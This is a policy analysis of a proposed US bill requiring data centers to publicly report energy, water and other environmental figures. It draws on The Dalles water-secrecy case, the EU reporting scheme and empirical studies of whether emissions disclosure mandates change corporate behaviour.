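Google has run data centers in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, since 2006. In 2021, when Google planned to build more, The Oregonian newspaper asked the city how much water the existing ones used. The city refused to say, arguing that the figure was Google's trade secret. When the county district attorney ordered it to release the records, the city sued the newspaper. Google paid the city's legal costs.

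While the case was pending, the city council approved a $28.5 million agreement with Google to expand the water system. Residents had to judge the deal without knowing how much water the company was already using. The city gave up the case in December 2022 and released ten years of records. Google's use had nearly tripled in five years and accounted for more than a quarter of the city's water use.

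Google now publishes water figures for its individual sites, and it is hard to find any competitive damage from the release. This is good evidence against claims that annual water use is a vital trade secret. However, the council voted more than a year before the figures came out, which shows that even a weak claim can delay disclosure until after a decision is made.

A federal report might have made Google's water use public earlier, but a company equally unwilling to disclose its use could now rely on the *Argus Leader* ruling. Oregon law protects trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. Exemption 4 has no such exception, so a federal court would not consider whether a town urgently needed the figure before a vote.

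### The European Union's reporting scheme

The European Union already requires data centers to report, and secrecy has been one of the rule's main weaknesses. Under a 2023 energy efficiency law and its technical rules, Delegated Regulation 2024/1364, data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power must report every year. Many of these sites are far too small for the American bill to cover.

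Under the European scheme, operators report total energy use, the energy used by computing equipment, total water use and how much of that water is drinking water. They also report reused heat, renewable energy, floor area, server and storage capacity, and data traffic. The authorities use these figures to calculate PUE, WUE, the share of energy reused and the share that is renewable. The scheme does not cover noise, light, local air pollution or electronic waste, so the American bill is broader in subject matter.

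The European Commission adopted the technical rules in March 2024 and set the first reporting deadline for 15 September of that year, with later reports due each May. Well under half of the sites thought to be covered filed in the first round. National governments have to enforce the duty to report, but the 2023 law gave them until October 2025, after the first two deadlines, to write most of its requirements, including penalties, into their own laws.

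The 2023 law required operators to publish their information, except for business secrets. The technical rules then treated the figures for individual data centers as confidential because they could affect the operators' commercial interests. The public European database gives totals and averages for countries and for the Union. A Frankfurt resident can use it to find the average efficiency of German data centers, but not the efficiency of a particular one nearby.

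The American bill could fail in the same way. Its main text, too, requires publication but makes an exception for commercial information and leaves an agency to decide later how much that exception covers. Its starting point is better, because EPA would have to publish the operators' own reports instead of only regional totals. To withhold every site's figures, the agency would have to justify using exemption 4 for each kind of information, and a newspaper could challenge that decision in court.

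A single federal agency would also enforce the American rules, so enforcement would not depend on 27 governments moving at different speeds. But the low response in Europe suggests that many operators won't report if enforcement is weak, and a fine that EPA may choose never to impose is unlikely to work much better. The sponsors could improve the bill by copying Europe's fixed filing date and its separate figures for each site. If the law itself also made annual electricity and water use public, as the Clean Air Act does for emission data, operators would have much less room to claim that those figures are confidential.

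## Does publishing the figures change what companies do?

Because the bill sets no limits on water or electricity use, any environmental improvement would depend on how people responded to the published figures.

Neighbors, investors or customers could press an operator with poor figures to do better. Managers could notice waste they had never measured, or discover that a rival cools a similar building with half the water. Legislators could use the reports to write limits, and companies might improve beforehand, hoping to avoid them.

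Each of these responses needs a different kind of report. If measurement alone makes managers more careful, EIA's confidential survey could do as much good as a public EPA report. Comparison with rivals requires detailed figures for each site but little public attention. Neighbors need a figure they can find and understand, and some power over the operator. *Mandatory CSR and Sustainability Reporting* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2019) reviews the research on such mandates and warns that they can backfire if companies try to manage the published information.

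### The Toxics Release Inventory

EPA's Toxics Release Inventory has published factories' releases of listed chemicals since the late 1980s. Reported releases fell sharply, and many researchers credit publication for the drop, according to *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023). Journalists and campaigners focused on the worst performers, which gave those companies a reason to improve.

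It is harder to tell how much of the reported fall was real. Companies estimate many of their releases, so a new formula can lower the reported figure without any change in emissions. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with readings from EPA's air monitors and found that the readings did not always confirm large reported falls. EPA has also changed the list of chemicals that companies must report over the years.

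*Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) accounts for changes to the list by following the same chemicals and industries from 1992 to 2023. If one of its 7,447 factories filed no report in a given year, the study counts that factory's releases as zero. This is reasonable if the factory had closed, but if it was still operating and failed to file, the study would miss its releases.

The inventory is weak evidence that publication itself caused the fall, even if the reports were accurate. Other pollution rules tightened during the same period, and most of the original factories had to start reporting at the same time, which left no obvious group to compare them with. Data center reports would at least be more reliable on metered water and electricity.

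### Four studies with comparison groups

Later studies compare companies that had to report with others that did not, before and after the rule began. If emissions fall by 10 percent in the first group and 3 percent in the second, the estimated effect of the rule is a reduction of roughly 7 percentage points. This estimate is valid only if emissions in the two groups would have changed at the same rate without the rule.

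Tomar uses this method to study EPA's greenhouse gas program, as do Yang, Muller and Liang in *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (2021). *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) applies it to a British rule for listed companies. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studies drinking water reports in Massachusetts.

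| Study | Who had to report | Comparison group | Difference after the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomar | US industrial facilities, excluding power plants | Canadian facilities, which already reported | 7.9% lower emissions |
| Yang and colleagues | Power plants in EPA's program | Power plants outside it | 7% lower emissions per megawatt-hour |
| Downar and colleagues | 24 listed UK companies | 104 listed companies elsewhere in the EU | About 8% lower direct emissions |
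| Bennear and Olmstead | Larger water suppliers, which had to mail reports to customers | Smaller suppliers, which did not | 30–44% fewer violations |

### Learning from rivals' figures

American facilities began measuring their emissions in 2010, but EPA did not publish the figures until January 2012. This delay helped Tomar separate the effect of publication from that of measurement. Emissions fell relative to Canada's only after publication. Tomar also estimated emissions for 2008 and 2009 and found no clear effect from measurement and confidential reporting, but that result is consistent with anything from a 3.1 percent fall to an 11 percent rise.

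There is more detailed evidence that companies cut emissions after comparing themselves with rivals. Facilities that were dirtier than their local competitors in the published 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures, which EPA had not yet published, did not predict those cuts. Companies that regularly looked up competitors' financial filings reduced emissions by 7.4 percentage points more than others. Capital spending also rose relative to that of Canadian companies, which suggests that some companies bought better equipment.

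Cuts were also about 5 percentage points larger where a state's senators tended to support climate bills, but Tomar found no strong sign of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. Fear of fines is unlikely to explain the cuts, because EPA had taken no enforcement action under the program when Tomar wrote.

The main weakness is the comparison with Canada, which supplies only a tenth of the sample. Something that affected only American factories in 2012 and 2013, such as cheap shale gas, could explain part of the fall, although Tomar adjusts for regional gas prices.

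If companies improve because they see their rivals' figures, the level of detail matters a great deal. The greenhouse gas program often publishes emissions for individual boilers and furnaces. The Barragán and Beyer bill does not expressly require even separate figures for each site, and competitors could learn almost nothing from a single national total for each operator.

### Cleaner plants but no cleaner companies

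Power plants reported their emissions to the government before 2010, so Yang, Muller and Liang could use actual figures from 2004 to 2018. The new program made those figures much easier to find and compare. Plants in the program reduced their emission rates by about 130 pounds of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. Unlike Tomar, they found signs of investor pressure, because rates fell more at plants owned by companies in the S&P 500 stock index.

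Yang and colleagues found no fall, however, in the average emission rate across all of a company's plants. Emission rates rose by 25 to 56 percent at small plants that were exempt from reporting but whose owners also had reporting plants. The researchers conclude that companies shifted emissions to the exempt plants. In the later journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang again report that the reduction disappears at the company level.

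That finding relies on a small comparison group. About 93 percent of the 744 yearly company records come from companies with at least one reporting plant, which leaves only about 50 from companies with none. Shifting is a real possibility, but the size of the increase at exempt plants is very uncertain.

Cheap natural gas also makes the 7 percent figure uncertain, because many coal plants switched to gas in these years. The researchers ask why a coal plant just above the program's 25,000-ton threshold would switch more readily than one just below it. But a coal plant that emitted 25,000 tons a year would generate only about 3 megawatts on average, and very few are that small. The study therefore mostly compares large plants with small ones that burn oil or gas, so cheap gas may account for some of the difference. Yang and colleagues also cite earlier research by Daniel Matisoff that found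 state reporting programs had no effect on power plants' emissions.

NBER's summary for general readers, *Emissions Disclosure Requirements Lower CO₂ Output* (2021), reports that large plants' emissions fell by more than 7 percent, but the study it summarizes measured emissions per megawatt-hour. A plant that cut its rate by 7 percent but generated 20 percent more electricity would emit about 12 percent more in total.

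### Annual reports in Britain

Since 2013, listed British companies have had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Many of the same emissions were already public in a European register, but it listed them by factory, and readers had to work out which company owned each one. The 8 percent fall in emissions therefore came from adding up existing figures and putting them in front of shareholders. Emissions also fell by about 10 percent relative to sales, and profit margins did not change significantly.

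The sample included only 24 British companies, so a few unusual ones could affect the result. The researchers could not rule out that companies moved emissions outside Europe. They also counted only direct emissions, so a factory that shut down its own generator and bought electricity would look cleaner. The study is therefore a poor guide to data centers, because most of their emissions come from the electricity they buy.

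*Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, by Tan, Luo and Su, offers some evidence that companies do more than move their emissions elsewhere. It compares countries and finds that mandatory disclosure also lowers emissions from purchased electricity and supply chains, although the effect depends on national institutions.

### Water reports in the mail

A 1996 law required American water suppliers to give their customers an annual report on contaminants and violations of drinking water rules. The Massachusetts study covers 517 water systems from 1990 to 2003. It found a 30 to 44 percent fall in violations, by far the largest effect in the table.

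Data center reports are unlikely to have as large an effect as the water suppliers' reports. Water suppliers already had legal limits to meet, and regulators could act if they failed. Most data centers have no comparable limit on their annual water use. The larger suppliers may also have had more money and staff to fix problems.

The study is more useful as a guide to how to present the figures. The suppliers mailed their reports to customers, while EPA would post data center reports on a website that few residents may visit. A local utility could reach more residents by enclosing a one-page summary with its water bills.

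### Improving one figure at the expense of another

Companies may neglect areas they do not have to report on. In *The Externalities of ESG Disclosure*, Jiang, Kang and Liang (2024) found that Chinese companies required to disclose their contributions to an anti-poverty campaign donated more but also polluted more.

The result was better under a broader Chinese rule from 2008, which required companies to report on their social responsibility. Chen, Hung and Wang, in *The effect of mandatory CSR disclosure on firm profitability and social externalities*, found that the companies' profitability fell. According to Downar and colleagues, the study also found less wastewater and sulfur dioxide pollution in the cities most affected by the rule.

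A data center operator embarrassed by its water use could switch to air cooling, which uses more electricity. This is a good argument for the bill's broad list of subjects, because readers could see both changes in the same report, whereas a survey of only energy or only water would miss the tradeoff.

Voluntary reports have a worse problem, since companies can choose what to disclose and when. Li, Li and colleagues find in *Whether voluntary GHG disclosure could help improve subsequent GHG performance* that such disclosure often hides worsening emissions performance in developed economies.

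### Why data centers may respond differently

None of these studies covers data centers, and few of the industries they cover were growing nearly as fast. In Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's reference case, data centers would use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030. If reporting cut that by 8 percent, data centers would still use 597 terawatt-hours, more than three times as much as in 2023. The saving would be about a sixth of the laboratory's forecast range, so nobody could detect it in the national total.

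According to the bill's findings, in the text published by the U.S. Congress, AI's energy use is growing "despite ongoing efficiency gains", and AI's environmental harms include "rebound effects". A rebound effect occurs when greater efficiency makes a service cheaper and people use more of it. The bill would require operators to report total energy and water use as well as intensity, so readers could tell whether greater efficiency had reduced the total.

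The most efficient operators also have little room to improve their buildings. Google's average PUE is 1.09, so eliminating all cooling and other overhead would save only about 8 percent of its electricity. A site at the global survey average of 1.54 could save about the same share by reaching 1.42. Comparison with rivals would therefore help less efficient operators most. Water use can probably be improved more, because operators can change the cooling system or use recycled water.

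Customers are unlikely to apply much pressure. Someone who asks a chatbot a question does not know which data center handles it. Businesses that rent computing power can often choose a region, but they usually care more about price, speed and legal limits on where they can keep their data. A large customer with its own climate targets could demand a cleaner site before signing a long lease, but few customers have that much influence.

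Neighbors have more leverage, because operators often need local permits, water connections and tax breaks. That leverage is greatest before construction, when the bill would provide no figures for the site. They regain it if the operator wants to expand. A town could make a tax break for the second phase depend on how much water the first phase used. An annual report would make that condition easier to enforce.

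Data center companies could also face a stronger threat of regulation than the factories in Tomar's study did, since many companies then had little reason to expect a national climate law. Voters have just approved dozens of local restrictions on data centers. EPA's leaders have ruled out national standards, so companies would have more reason to worry about states, towns and the next administration than about the current EPA. The bill would add some pressure by requiring three agencies to recommend further action to Congress after the first reports.

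### Staying below 50 megawatts

A company planning a 96-megawatt project could avoid reporting by building two 48-megawatt sites several miles apart. Building two halls on one campus would not avoid it, because the bill counts connected sites together.

Splitting a project to avoid reporting is expensive, since each site needs its own land, staff and grid connection. The paperwork for a broad report might cost less than $10,000 a year, so only a company determined to keep its figures secret would have much reason to split. A 500-megawatt campus would have to become ten separate sites, which would be impractical for training a large model on closely linked chips. The incentive to avoid reporting is strongest just above the threshold, where a developer could reduce a 52-megawatt design to 50 megawatts and owe no report.

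Operators of existing sites would find it harder to stop reporting under the bill than under the greenhouse gas program. Under that program, a facility can stop after its emissions stay below 25,000 tons for five years, or below 15,000 tons for three. Under the bill, running a large site less often would not end the reporting requirement.

Operators can move computing work much more easily than they can relocate a data center, because they can send a chatbot's questions to a different site in a fraction of a second. A company with one 100-megawatt site and five 40-megawatt sites would have to report only on the largest, so it could lower its published energy and water use by shifting work to the smaller sites. It could do this only if those sites had spare chips, which may be rare while demand is growing fast.

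*Measuring Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Mahieux, Sapra and Zhang, 2025) suggests, based on a theoretical model, that mandatory disclosure can be worthwhile even though it moves some emissions elsewhere. Yang and colleagues favor reporting without thresholds. A practical compromise would require any company with a site above 50 megawatts to report on all its sites above 1 megawatt, the threshold in EIA's proposed survey. The company would then gain nothing from moving work between its own American sites.

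### How large an effect to expect

If EPA publishes figures for each site, a fair guess is that within a few years reporting sites would be 5 to 10 percent more efficient in their use of energy or water than they would otherwise be. The effect across a whole company could be close to zero if the company moved work to smaller sites.

The illustrative 50-megawatt site consumes 117 million liters of water a year, so an 8 percent cut would save about 9 million liters. If the operator then added an identical building with the same improvement, the site would consume 84 percent more water than it did before the cut. A town worried about its aquifer would need a limit on total water use as well as reporting.

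Sites with unusually bad figures might improve much more than average, as the dirtiest facilities did in Tomar's study. But Yang and colleagues cite earlier research which found that, after a disclosure rule, cleaner electricity companies became cleaner while dirtier ones changed little.

There is even less evidence on noise, light and electronic waste, since none of the four main studies measured them. Europe's scheme cannot yet show what publishing data center figures would do, because its public database has no figures for individual sites. EPA could test the effect of publication by choosing half the operators at random to start reporting a year before the rest. Researchers could then compare the two groups' sites.
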